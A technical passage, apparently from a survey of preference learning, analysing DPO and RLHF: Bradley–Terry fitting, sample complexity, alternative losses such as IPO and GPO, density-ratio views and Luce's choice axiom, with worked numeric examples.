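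An exact version of two-stage RLHF would have the same problem, since its reward model minimises the same loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids the problem in practice because developers regularise their reward models, which keeps the fitted reward gap finite and lets β work as intended in the second stage. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit.

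This explanation is plausible, but the protection comes from stopping the fit early, which DPO can do too. If a developer stops fitting the reward model at a gap of 3 and then solves the second stage exactly, the policy's log-ratio shifts by 3/β. A DPO run that stops at a margin of 3 gives the same shift. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping is an option. How much it matters depends on the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent on a single pair, each further unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before, so a short run leaves the margin modest. Adam, the optimiser in their experiments, rescales gradients as they shrink and reaches a much larger margin in the same number of steps. Two-stage RLHF does have the practical advantage that a developer can fit the reward model once and then try several values of β. The bandit experiments compared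 DPO only with IPO, so they do not test whether an underfitted reward model gives better results.

Proposition 4 of the same paper establishes that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever the reward-model loss has a minimiser, even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. This follows from the change of coordinates. With one label per pair and a flexible model, the loss has no minimiser. The proposition therefore applies better to the population loss, where preferences are rarely unanimous, than to the loss that developers minimise on a dataset. On a dataset, what each method produces depends on how and when its training stops.

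### How the error shrinks with more data

When the estimate is finite, its precision depends on how evenly matched the responses are. If annotators compare two responses m times, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 1/√(m p(1 − p)), where p is the preference probability. With a hundred comparisons at p = 80%, the gap is 1.39 and the standard error is 0.25. At p = 99%, the gap is 4.6 and the standard error is 1.0, because annotators choose the less preferred response in only about one comparison in a hundred.

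DPO divides these errors by β. When β is 0.1, a standard error of 0.25 in the reward gap becomes 2.5 in the policy's log-ratio, or a factor of 12 in the odds between the two responses.

A Bradley–Terry fit can also use indirect evidence. If A beats B with odds of 4 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, the model implies that A beats C with odds of 8 to 1, even if nobody has compared them. This inference depends heavily on the Bradley–Terry assumption. According to *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017), a connected graph of comparisons is enough for consistent estimation in parametric models such as Bradley–Terry. Under weaker assumptions about how preferences follow an underlying order, some connected graphs are not enough, however many times judges repeat the comparisons.

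Indirect evidence is less precise than direct evidence. If judges compare ten items in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third and so on, the estimated gap between the first and last items is the sum of nine estimated gaps, so its variance is nine times that of a single gap if all nine are equally precise. Random comparisons are much more efficient than a chain. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) showed that slightly more than the order of n log n comparisons of random pairs are enough to learn the scores of n items. With fewer, the comparison graph may be disconnected. For a thousand items, n log n is about 7,000, while the number of possible pairs is almost 500,000.

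Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the shape of the graph affects the error. With d items and n comparisons, the squared error of the estimated gaps, averaged over the pairs that judges compared, is of order d/n for any connected graph. The bound on the total squared error of the d rewards is this quantity divided by λ₂, the graph's algebraic connectivity, which is zero if the graph splits into two unconnected parts and small if only a few comparisons connect the parts. Their analysis assumes a known limit on the size of the rewards, and they proved that the worst-case error is infinite without one.

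Bong and Rinaldo removed this assumption by weighting each comparison by the information it provides, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one item beats the other. An even match counts for 0.25, one that the favorite wins 80% of the time for 0.16, and one that the favorite wins 99% of the time for 0.0099. Their error bound depends only on the gaps between items that judges compared, so a wide range of rewards does less harm if most comparisons are between items of similar strength. In simulations with 100 items, the error grew at roughly the same rate as their bound and much more slowly than the earlier bound. They also showed that a finite estimate exists with probability at least 1 − 2/√d for d items if the information-weighted graph is well enough connected. This guarantees a probability of at least 80% for 100 items but gives no guarantee for two.

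A preference dataset usually has two responses per prompt, and may have tens of thousands of prompts with a single pair each. The classical theorems instead assume many items in one comparison graph. In a tabular class, each new prompt adds one label and one unknown gap, so adding prompts never improves the estimate of any gap. DPO can be consistent only if each pair has many labels or if the network generalises correctly from one prompt to another.

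The simplest model of generalisation is a linear reward, r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y), where φ lists d features of the prompt and response and w gives their weights. This leaves d unknowns, however many prompts there are. Banghua Zhu, Jiantao Jiao and Michael Jordan bounded the error for such rewards in 2023. According to Pukdee and colleagues, the bound measures the error in w along the directions in which the compared responses differ. If a feature is always the same in both responses of a pair, its weight cannot be estimated, just as the gap between two groups of items cannot be estimated if no item in one group is ever compared with an item in the other.

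### Counting parameters in DPO and RLHF

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, used linear rewards to compare the two methods. The reward has d_R features. The policy is log-linear, which means that its log-probabilities are a weighted sum of d_P features, up to a constant for each prompt. They assumed that the Bradley–Terry model is true, that both classes contain the right answer and that each method solves its optimisation problem exactly. Apart from factors for how well the compared pairs cover the features, the shortfall on the KL-regularised objective is then of order

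√(d_R/n) for two-stage RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

The second rate follows from the formula for the optimum. A policy's shortfall is β KL(π ‖ π*). If the fitted rewards have errors with variance v, the policy's log-probabilities have errors with variance v/β², and the KL divergence is about half that variance. The shortfall is therefore about v/(2β), and v shrinks in proportion to d_P/n.

Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better when the sample is small or the reward has fewer dimensions than the policy, and that DPO does better when the sample is large and the dimensions are equal. The second conclusion cannot be right if the reward and policy use the same features and the reference policy is log-linear, because the implicit rewards of log-linear policies are then exactly the linear rewards. Both methods fit the same reward and arrive at the same policy, so they have the same shortfall.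 The derivation above applies equally to RLHF with exact optimisation, which suggests that RLHF's slower rate is an artefact of the proof.

The conclusion about small samples is also doubtful for language models. The rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 1 in expected reward. When there are fewer comparisons than parameters, which the paper describes as usual for language models, the bounds exceed 1 (ignoring constants) and cannot distinguish between the methods.

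The case for RLHF is stronger when the reward is simpler than the policy. Suppose annotators care about ten known features, but the policy needs a thousand parameters. With 10,000 comparisons, the rate for RLHF is √(10/10,000), or about 0.03. According to Nika and colleagues, the best β for DPO is of order √(d_P/n), which gives a rate of √(1,000/10,000), or about 0.32. RLHF has to learn only ten numbers from the labels. It then finds the policy by generating responses and scoring them, which takes computation but no further labels.

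In practice, the reward model is often the same network as the policy with one extra layer that outputs a number, so RLHF has no advantage in parameter count. It would have an advantage only if human preferences were simpler in some way that training could exploit.

Nika and colleagues also considered a reward outside the linear class. If the best linear reward is wrong by up to ε, the bound for RLHF has an extra term of 2ε that more data cannot remove. The bound for DPO has an extra term that shrinks with β. This comparison favours DPO partly because they assume that the log-linear class still contains the optimal policy.

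### What the fit means if the model is wrong

All of the error rates above assume that some reward explains the preferences. Pukdee and colleagues asked what the Bradley–Terry loss recovers when none does. Consider one pair with preference probability p, and let q be the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q),

where H(p) is the entropy of the labels, which training cannot change, and the divergence is between two coin flips with probabilities p and q. The population loss averages this over all pairs according to how often the dataset compares them. Minimising it therefore gives the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences in KL divergence, weighted by the frequency of each comparison. The same is true of DPO with a tabular policy class.

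The weighting can change which response gets the highest reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used an example with four actions, in which the first beats the second 99% of the time. The second beats the third, the third beats the first, and the fourth beats each of the others, in each case 75% of the time. The table shows the rewards that minimise the population loss for two ways of choosing pairs, with the first action's reward set to zero.

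| Action | All pairs equally often | Almost always the first against the second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | −0.5 | −4.6 |
| Third | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | −0.3 |

In the last column, the few remaining comparisons are spread evenly over the other five pairs. The preferences are the same in both columns, yet the best action changes from the fourth to the first. When all pairs are compared equally often, the fit gives the first action a 63% chance of beating the second, although the true chance is 99%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that DPO picked the first action at β = 0.1, and they attribute this to the 99% preference. But with a uniform reference policy and equally frequent comparisons, minimising the population loss makes the fourth action the most probable at every β, so an uneven sample of comparisons may explain their result.

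Pukdee and colleagues also give an exact condition for the model to be right. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that the dataset contains prompt x with y preferred and y′ rejected. The Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences if and only if some positive function h satisfies

P(x, y, y′)/P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y)/h(x, y′)

for every pair that the dataset compares. The left side is the odds that y beats y′, and h plays the part of Zermelo's strengths. It follows that the odds around any loop must multiply to one. For items of strengths 4, 2 and 1, they are 2 × 2 × 1/4 = 1. For the first three actions in the table, they are 99 × 3 × 3 = 891.

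Checking this condition requires at least three responses to the same prompt. If every prompt has only two responses, a tabular model can match any preference probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the condition holds automatically and the data cannot show that the model is wrong for any single prompt.

Some datasets satisfy the condition because of how developers build them. Suppose that, for each prompt, the preferred response comes from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected response comes independently from another, p₋. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the preferences then follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the reward

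r(x, y) = log( p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x) ).

Substituting p₊(y|x) p₋(y′|x) into the condition gives h = p₊/p₋, which proves the result. As a partial converse, one can construct independent distributions that produce any given preferences following a Bradley–Terry model.

The theorem applies to pairs of large-model and small-model responses like those for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, as long as no later filtering makes the two responses depend on each other. The Bradley–Terry assumption is then true, but the reward measures only how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a response. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

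π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × ( p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x) )^(1/β).

If the small model is also the reference and β is 1, the optimal policy is the large model. At β = 0.1, the policy overshoots the large model. If the large model gives a response twice as often as the small one, the small model's probability for that response is multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, before rescaling. These results describe the optimum of the population loss, not of the loss on a dataset with one label per pair.

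For finite samples, Pukdee and colleagues relate the accuracy of a fit to two properties of the data. The first is the true margin between two responses, which is the difference in their rewards. If the error in the estimated margin is smaller than the true margin, the fit ranks the two responses correctly. The second is connectivity, which they define for any class of reward functions. For any two functions in the class, one can divide how much they disagree on the pairs in the dataset by how much they disagree over the responses of interest. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio, so it is near zero if two functions can agree on all the compared pairs and still differ widely elsewhere. Pukdee and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the margins is inversely proportional to connectivity. In the tabular case, connectivity equals the algebraic connectivity in Shah and colleagues'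 bound multiplied by the number of items.

They tested the effects of margins and connectivity on synthetic data with 16 prompts, 16 responses and a small neural network supplying the true rewards. When they spaced the rewards evenly without changing their order, which widened the narrowest margins, the learned ranking became much more accurate if data were scarce, but the advantage faded as the data grew. They then varied which responses appeared as rejected ones, from almost always bad to almost always good. Both extremes lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the rejected responses to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide.

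When the reward gap between two responses is large, the pair is easy to put in order, but Bong and Rinaldo's weights show that it provides little information about the size of the gap. DPO uses both the order and the size, because the policy's log-ratio depends on the fitted gap divided by β. A model trained on easy pairs can therefore favour the right response, but far too strongly or too weakly.

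## DPO as binary classification and contrastive learning

One can also derive the DPO loss without a model of human choice, by treating each comparison as an example for a binary classifier. Each example is a prompt with two responses in some order, labeled +1 if the annotator preferred the first response and −1 if the second. The classifier's score is the first response's implicit reward minus the second's, and its prediction is the sign of the score. The margin is the label times the score, and the DPO loss is the logistic regression loss on this margin. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of both the label and the score, which leaves the margin unchanged, so the classifier needs no intercept.

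The classification error is the share of pairs with a negative margin. Gradient methods cannot minimise it directly, because the error on a pair drops from one to zero as the margin crosses zero and is flat everywhere else. The logistic loss is a smooth substitute. The loss divided by log 2 is never below the error, so an average loss of 0.2 guarantees that at most 29% of pairs are in the wrong order.

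### Earlier methods for ranking search results

Search-engine researchers had trained such classifiers for years, using queries, documents, and judgments about which of two documents was more relevant to a query. Ranking support vector machines, which Thorsten Joachims trained on search-engine clicks in 2002, apply the hinge loss to the difference between two documents' scores. RankBoost, which Yoav Freund and colleagues published in full in 2003, uses the exponential loss. For RankNet (2005), Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft used a neural network to compute the scores and trained it with the logistic loss. If the query is a prompt and the documents are responses, RankNet's loss on a pair where one document is judged definitely more relevant is the same as the reward-model loss in RLHF.

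DPO changes only the form of RankNet's score. RankNet's network can give a document any number, whereas DPO's score is the implicit reward, which is computed from probabilities that must sum to one. For a tabular policy class, this constraint does not limit which preferences the model can represent, because it only fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. But while a search engine ranks documents that already exist, a model trained with DPO generates responses by sampling from π, and it may well generate one that nobody compared.

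A classifier can therefore classify a pair correctly while the model becomes less likely to produce the preferred response. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on a single prompt where "Sure" was preferred to "Yes". The probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, and both can fall while the difference grows. Razin and colleagues found similar results when they replaced the logistic loss with a squared one.

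### A recipe for preference losses

The logistic loss is one of many classification losses. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO; Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies a chosen classification loss f to DPO's margin u and averages over the dataset, giving the objective E[f(u)]. The table lists the six losses the paper considers, with the value of each at four margins. The last column gives the margin that minimises 0.8 f(u) + 0.2 f(−u), the population loss on a pair when 80% of annotators prefer one response.

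| Loss | f(u) | Existing method | u = −1 | u = 0 | u = 1 | u = 5 | Best margin at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−u)) | DPO | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.007 | 1.39 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | SLiC | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared | (u − 1)² | IPO | 4 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0.6 |
| Exponential | e^(−u) | none | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.69 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − u)² | none | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
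| Savage | 1/(1 + e^u)² | none | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.00004 | 1.39 |

Yao Zhao and colleagues proposed SLiC-HF, a version of sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) for human feedback, in May 2023, the same month as DPO. SLiC-HF does not match the table entry exactly, because its hinge loss compares the log-probabilities of the two responses without dividing by a reference policy, and a supervised term keeps the model close to its starting point. For the IPO entry, the original paper's τ is half of the β used here. The Savage loss is not convex, although Tang and colleagues list it among the convex losses.

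The squared loss is an unusual choice for a classifier because it penalizes large margins even when the pair is in the right order. A margin of 5 gives a loss of 16, the same as a margin of −3. IPO uses this loss deliberately, because penalizing large margins stops the policy from moving too far from the reference policy.

GPO's Theorem 1 extends the equivalence between DPO and two-stage RLHF to every f. Fitting a reward model with loss f and then solving the KL-regularised objective exactly gives the same policy as minimising E[f(u)] directly over policies. The proof uses the substitution that produced DPO, which does not depend on the logistic function. The equivalence does require a global minimum and a policy class that can reach it.

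The theorem compares two routes with the same f, so it does not make the rows of the table equivalent. With β at 0.1, an 80% preference shifts the log of the probability ratio by 13.9 under the logistic loss, by 10 under the hinge loss and by 6 under the squared loss. The hinge loss also gives 10 for a 55% preference, so it trains the policy to make the same shift for a narrow majority as for a large one.

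### Siding with the majority

All six margins in the last column are positive, so every loss favours the response that most annotators prefer. Tang and colleagues require f′(0) < 0, so the loss falls as the margin rises through zero. If a share p of annotators prefer the first response, the expected loss at margin u is p f(u) + (1 − p) f(−u), which has slope (2p − 1) f′(0) at u = 0. When p is above one half, this slope is negative, so for a convex f the minimum lies at a positive margin. Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe based a general theory on this condition in 2006. A convex loss that satisfies it is consistent for classification, which means that with unlimited data and freedom to choose any score for any example, minimising the loss also minimises the classification error.

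Reward models and DPO can't score a pair freely, because the score has to be the difference between two numbers, one for each response. Tang and colleagues claim the guarantee only for models that score a pair as a whole, and conjecture that some of it carries over when the Bradley–Terry model is roughly right. The guarantee can fail even when the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking. Suppose annotators compare three responses equally often, and A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. The majority ranks A first, B second and C third. The logistic loss nevertheless gives B the highest reward and puts A's chance against B at 43%, because B beats C so often. With a uniform reference policy, DPO would make B the most likely response.

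### What holds the policy back

The DPO loss has no separate KL term, so the shape of f has to do the work of keeping the policy near the reference. Write ρ for the margin divided by β, which is how far training has moved the log-ratio of the two responses. Early in training ρ is small, and for smooth losses

E[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) + f′(0) β E[ρ] + ½ f″(0) β² E[ρ²].

Since f′(0) is negative, the second term rewards larger margins. The third penalises departures from the reference in either direction. The balance between the two depends on β times the ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)|. The ratio is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the logistic loss, so DPO with β = 0.2 initially behaves like IPO with β = 0.1 (in the table's units).

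When the policy is further from the reference, the effect of the loss depends on the tail of f. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep decreasing as the margin grows, so they keep pushing it up, though more and more weakly. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses stop pushing once the margin reaches 1, and the squared loss pulls the margin back if it goes past 1. Tang and colleagues repeated the three-action bandit experiment of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues with all six losses. At β = 1, the exponential and Savage losses led to a policy that always chose the winning action, as DPO had, while the hinge and truncated quadratic losses kept the policy closer to the reference, as IPO had.

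Tang and colleagues expect this to matter less in practice because people are almost never unanimous. But when each pair has only one label, only the tail of the loss or early stopping limits the effect.

The penalty on ρ² also averages over different responses than the KL divergence does. The penalty uses the responses that annotators compared, while the KL divergence uses responses sampled from the current policy. Tang and colleagues show that the two have the same gradient if the compared responses come from the current policy. On a fixed dataset, the penalty can be zero when the KL divergence is not. For example, suppose the reference policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the dataset compares only the first two responses. A policy of (0.05, 0.03, 0.92) leaves the ratio of those two unchanged, so ρ and the penalty are zero, but the KL divergence is 1.22.

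In a toy example with mixtures of three normal curves, Tang and colleagues found that the dataset's penalty had several local minima far from the reference. Gradient descent could settle in one of them while the KL divergence was still large. They then tracked both quantities while training language models to summarise. The two rose together when β was large but were unrelated when β was small. Where they rose together, the penalty went from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30. The paper describes the KL divergence as far more variable, but both grew by a factor of a hundred. It is more worrying that the two were unrelated at small β, where developers already have the least control over the policy.

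### Does the choice of loss matter?

Experiments by Tang and colleagues (2024) suggest that the choice of loss matters little once β is tuned. In the controlled experiment, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model both to relabel a summarisation dataset and to judge the results, so the true preferences were known. They trained much smaller models with each loss over a range of β, and measured their win rates against a strong fixed opponent every 2,000 steps. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point. The curves for the six losses looked alike, with similar peaks at a similar KL divergence.

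The losses reached those peaks at different values of β, around 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and around 10 for most of the others. Under the approximation above, β would differ by a factor of two for the logistic loss and not at all for the exponential loss, so the tails probably account for most of the gap. In a second experiment, which used the original human labels and PaLM 2 as judge, all six losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and their win rates were again similar.

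Newer and larger studies mostly agree. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO won 91.2% of comparisons and IPO won 91.4%. With an 8-billion-parameter model on the Arena-Hard benchmark, DPO scored 19.0% and IPO scored 19.1%.

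Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems with DPO and 19 variants, five runs each. DPO averaged 49.8% correct, the hinge loss 49.9% and IPO 52.4%. No variant beat DPO by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of tests. However, the test could easily have missed real differences of two or three points, since even the 4.1-point lead of the best variant, ORPO, was not significant. Li also used each method's default settings, so the results don't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of β. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, DPO scored higher than IPO, 83.9% to 81.4%.

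### Telling data from noise

The same logistic loss can also be used to learn a distribution. In noise-contrastive estimation, which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, a classifier learns to tell real data from artificial noise. The best possible score for an item is the log of its density ratio, which is its probability under the data distribution divided by its probability under the noise distribution. If the noise distribution is known, this score gives the data distribution. The method suits models whose normalising constant is impractical to compute, as Z(x) is in RLHF.

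In one version, the classifier must pick out the real item from a set that also contains several noise items. Its loss is −log[exp(s_real) / Σ_i exp(s_i)], where s_i is the score of item i and the sum covers all the items. The fraction has the same form as the probability of the first choice in a Plackett–Luce ranking, and with a single noise item the loss becomes −log σ(s_real − s_noise). *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) points out that this is the DPO loss, with the preferred response as the real item and the rejected response as the noise, and borrows sampling methods from that literature to produce better rejected responses. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) likewise identifies DPO with InfoNCE, a related loss from representation learning.

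Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, draw the stronger conclusion that RLHF with β = 1 is imitation of the preferred responses. They fit a model of the form π_ref × exp(r)/Z to the preferred responses by maximum likelihood, as in ordinary imitation. The loss for one prompt is −r(x, y_w) + log Z(x). They then estimate Z from just the two responses in the pair, giving each a weight of one half. Up to a constant, this yields the reward-model loss, −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

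DPO with β = 1 exactly reproduces the distribution of preferred responses if each rejected response is an independent draw from the reference policy. The noise distribution is then known, and the best score is the log-ratio of the preferred responses' distribution to π_ref. This does not hold for ordinary comparisons, where the rejected response is the one that lost to the preferred response. For example, suppose three responses have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the reference policy is uniform, and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and compare every pair equally often. The preferred responses are then distributed as (0.489, 0.333, 0.178), but DPO's optimum at β = 1 is (0.571, 0.286, 0.143), which gives the best response more probability than imitating the preferred responses would.

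The log density ratio of preferred to rejected responses differs from the reward here too. The strongest response makes up 48.9% of the winners and 17.8% of the losers, and the weakest makes up 17.8% of the winners and 48.9% of the losers. Their log density ratios differ by 2.02, but their rewards differ by only log 4, or 1.39. The two quantities match under the independence condition that Pukdee and colleagues identified, but people's choices between two samples generally do not meet it.

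Xiao and colleagues then propose direct imitation learning, which drops the Bradley–Terry model and estimates density ratios with other losses. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to agents that act over many turns, giving more weight to turns where the reference policy was uncertain.

### Learning from single responses

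A density ratio can be estimated without paired responses. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) assumes two separate collections of responses, one that people marked as good and one they marked as bad, with distributions p₊ and p₋. The method estimates p₋/p₊, and its learned distribution converges to p₊ as the data grow, whether or not any reward explains people's judgments. DPO has no such guarantee when the Bradley–Terry model is false.

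The guarantee requires the reference policy π_ref to equal t p₊ + (1 − t) p₋, with the same t for every prompt. If people label samples from the reference policy, t is the share they mark as good, and that share is probably lower for hard prompts. The assumption also means that π_ref is at least t p₊, so no response can be more than 1/t times as likely under the target policy p₊ as under π_ref. If people approve of half the samples, the target policy at most doubles the probability of any response, whereas DPO with a small β can raise the odds between two responses a millionfold. The guarantee therefore concerns a much more modest goal than maximising a reward. Higuchi and Suzuki also add a KL penalty to prevent the model from forgetting its earlier training, and this moves the optimum away from p₊.

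Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) uses pairs but scores each response separately. With u₊ and u₋ for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, its loss, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) gives it, is

−log σ(u₊) − ½ log σ(−u₊) − ½ log σ(−u₋).

NCA treats the preferred responses as data and an even mixture of preferred and rejected responses as noise. On a single pair, the preferred response's part of the loss is lowest when u₊ is log 2. The loss therefore favors keeping the preferred response above its reference probability, which addresses the failure that Razin and colleagues observed. DPO's loss, by contrast, depends only on the difference between the two scores.

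This indifference seems to have been an advantage in experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues. They compared four losses that depend on a difference between scores (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four that treat each response separately, including NCA. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the first four scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard and the others between 13.5% and 17.3%. A permutation test gave a p-value of 0.014, the lowest possible with two groups of four. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the first four also all scored higher than the others. The 3-billion-parameter model gave mixed results, and on the summaries nearly every method won over 90% of the time.

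They suggest that losses on single responses waste capacity. Such a loss changes when all the scores for a prompt rise or fall together, so training partly fits the overall level of those scores, which comparisons cannot determine. This is still a hypothesis, though it fits their finding that the gap appears at intermediate difficulty. Earlier studies of search ranking also often favoured pairwise losses.

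### Changing the weights but not the target

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) applies density-ratio methods to the two possible outcomes of a comparison. It estimates the probability that y_l beats y_w divided by the probability that y_w beats y_l. The model's estimate of this ratio is e^(−u), where u is DPO's margin. The ratio exists for any preferences, so this interpretation needs no assumption about how winners and losers arose. Masashi Sugiyama and colleagues had shown by 2012 that the main density-ratio estimators belong to one family, based on Bregman divergences, as *BSO* (2026) recounts. Logistic regression is a member of this family, and using it here yields DPO. *BSO* applies the same approach to safety training.

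With a tabular policy class, every loss in Kim and colleagues' family has the same population optimum as DPO, so all of them are proper losses for the preference probability. They differ only in how much weight they give each pair. In GPO, by contrast, changing f generally changes the optimum. Two older estimators, KLIEP and LSIF, give the losses e^(−u) − u and e^(−2u) − 2e^u, where u is the margin. At a margin of 5, the gradient that increases the margin has shrunk to about 1/75 of its initial size for DPO and about half for KLIEP, but has grown about 74-fold for LSIF.

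If annotators disagree about a pair, their opposing labels balance these forces at the same margin as in DPO. If a pair has only one label, nothing opposes the forces, and both losses fall without limit. Both losses therefore restrain the margin even less than DPO does, whereas IPO was designed to restrain it more.

For dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, KLIEP nevertheless matched DPO's win rate of 48.5% against the preferred responses in the dataset, and LSIF reached 50.5%. A new member of the family, scaled to match DPO's gradient at the start of training, reached 57.0% with more varied output. On Reddit summaries, its win rate was 61.0%, compared with 47.0% for DPO. Adding it to SimPO on Llama 3 8B raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 55.9%.

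These are the strongest results in favour of changing the loss, but they aren't conclusive. The dialogue win rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that each is based on about 200 comparisons and has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Kim and colleagues also used the same β and learning rate for every method in the dialogue and summary tests, but tried different values of their own loss's extra parameter. GPO's experiments showed that the best β can differ considerably between losses, so part of the advantage may come from tuning.

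## Which models of human choice the construction allows

DPO's derivation uses the Bradley–Terry model only to turn the difference between two rewards into a probability. The unknown term β log Z(x) cancels in any model that depends only on that difference. Another increasing function F could therefore replace the logistic function, and the loss would become −log F(u), where u is the margin. In Thurstone's model, for instance, F is the cumulative normal distribution. The derivation therefore gives no reason to prefer Bradley–Terry, but the model has two classical justifications.

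### Luce's axiom and random utility

According to Luce's choice axiom of 1959, the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on what else is available. If people choose tea twice as often as coffee when offered only those two, they must still do so when juice is on the menu. This property, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, implies that people choose each option in proportion to its strength, as at each step of a Plackett–Luce ranking. With strengths written as exp(r), this is the Luce–Shepard rule, and for two options it is the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues appealed to this rule when they chose their model, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recounts.

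The other justification assumes, as Thurstone did, that a person picks the response that makes the better impression. The impression is r + ε, where the noise ε is independent for each response and need not be normal. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) describes the whole family of such models, in which the preference probability is F(r_A − r_B) and the distribution of the noise determines F. Normal noise gives Thurstone's model. Gumbel noise, for which the probability that ε is below t is exp(−e^(−t)), gives the logistic function.

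With Gumbel noise, exp(−(r + ε)) has the same distribution as the waiting time for an event that happens at rate exp(r), and the best impression corresponds to the shortest wait. If one event happens four times an hour on average and another once an hour, the more frequent one comes first 4/5 of the time. The same argument works for any number of events, so Gumbel noise also gives Luce's rule for longer menus.

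Logistic and normal curves fit most data about equally well, but DPO magnifies the difference between them. If the normal curve is scaled so that both give 80% at a reward gap of log 4, a 99% preference corresponds to a gap of 4.60 under the logistic curve and 3.83 under the normal curve. At β = 0.1, the logistic version raises the odds of the preferred response by a factor about 2,000 times as large as the normal version does.

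### Near-identical responses

*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) traces the standard objection to Luce's axiom to Gérard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. Economists usually illustrate the objection with buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. Then a blue bus, identical except for its colour, starts running on the same route. The commuter should still drive half the time, but the axiom requires driving and the red bus to remain equally likely. Since the two buses are equally attractive, the commuter would then choose each of the three options a third of the time.

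Bobu, Scobee and colleagues tested this in *LESS is More* (2020) with people choosing a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. Other participants had two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there. Luce's rule predicts that the left path's share would fall to 23%, but 41% chose it. The second comparison used only 37 people's choices, which was enough to reject Luce's prediction but not to show that the share had fallen at all.

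Text has many such duplicates, because almost any response can be paraphrased. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) give an example in which 60% of people like one kind of response, 40% like another, and nobody cares about differences within a kind. Annotators choose from three responses, two of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. The majority splits its vote 30–30, and the minority's response wins with 40%. A fit that assumes Luce's axiom then gives the minority's response a reward log(4/3) higher than the others. At β = 0.1, DPO would multiply its odds against either of them by (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18. If annotators had instead compared pairs with one response of each kind, the majority's kind would have won 60% of the time, and DPO would have multiplied its odds against the minority's response by about 58.

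Xu and colleagues found the same reversal in a trained reward model. They used one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and had GPT-4 simulate annotators who chose GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. After training on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it picked the preferred answer less than half the time.

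Ordinary DPO avoids vote-splitting because it learns from pairs, so two copies of a response never compete against a third response in the same comparison. Copies can still change which pairs the dataset contains. This is harmless if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, because the same rewards then fit every pair. Otherwise, copies can change the ranking. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard regularised fit can shift substantially when someone adds near-duplicates, even if each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model.

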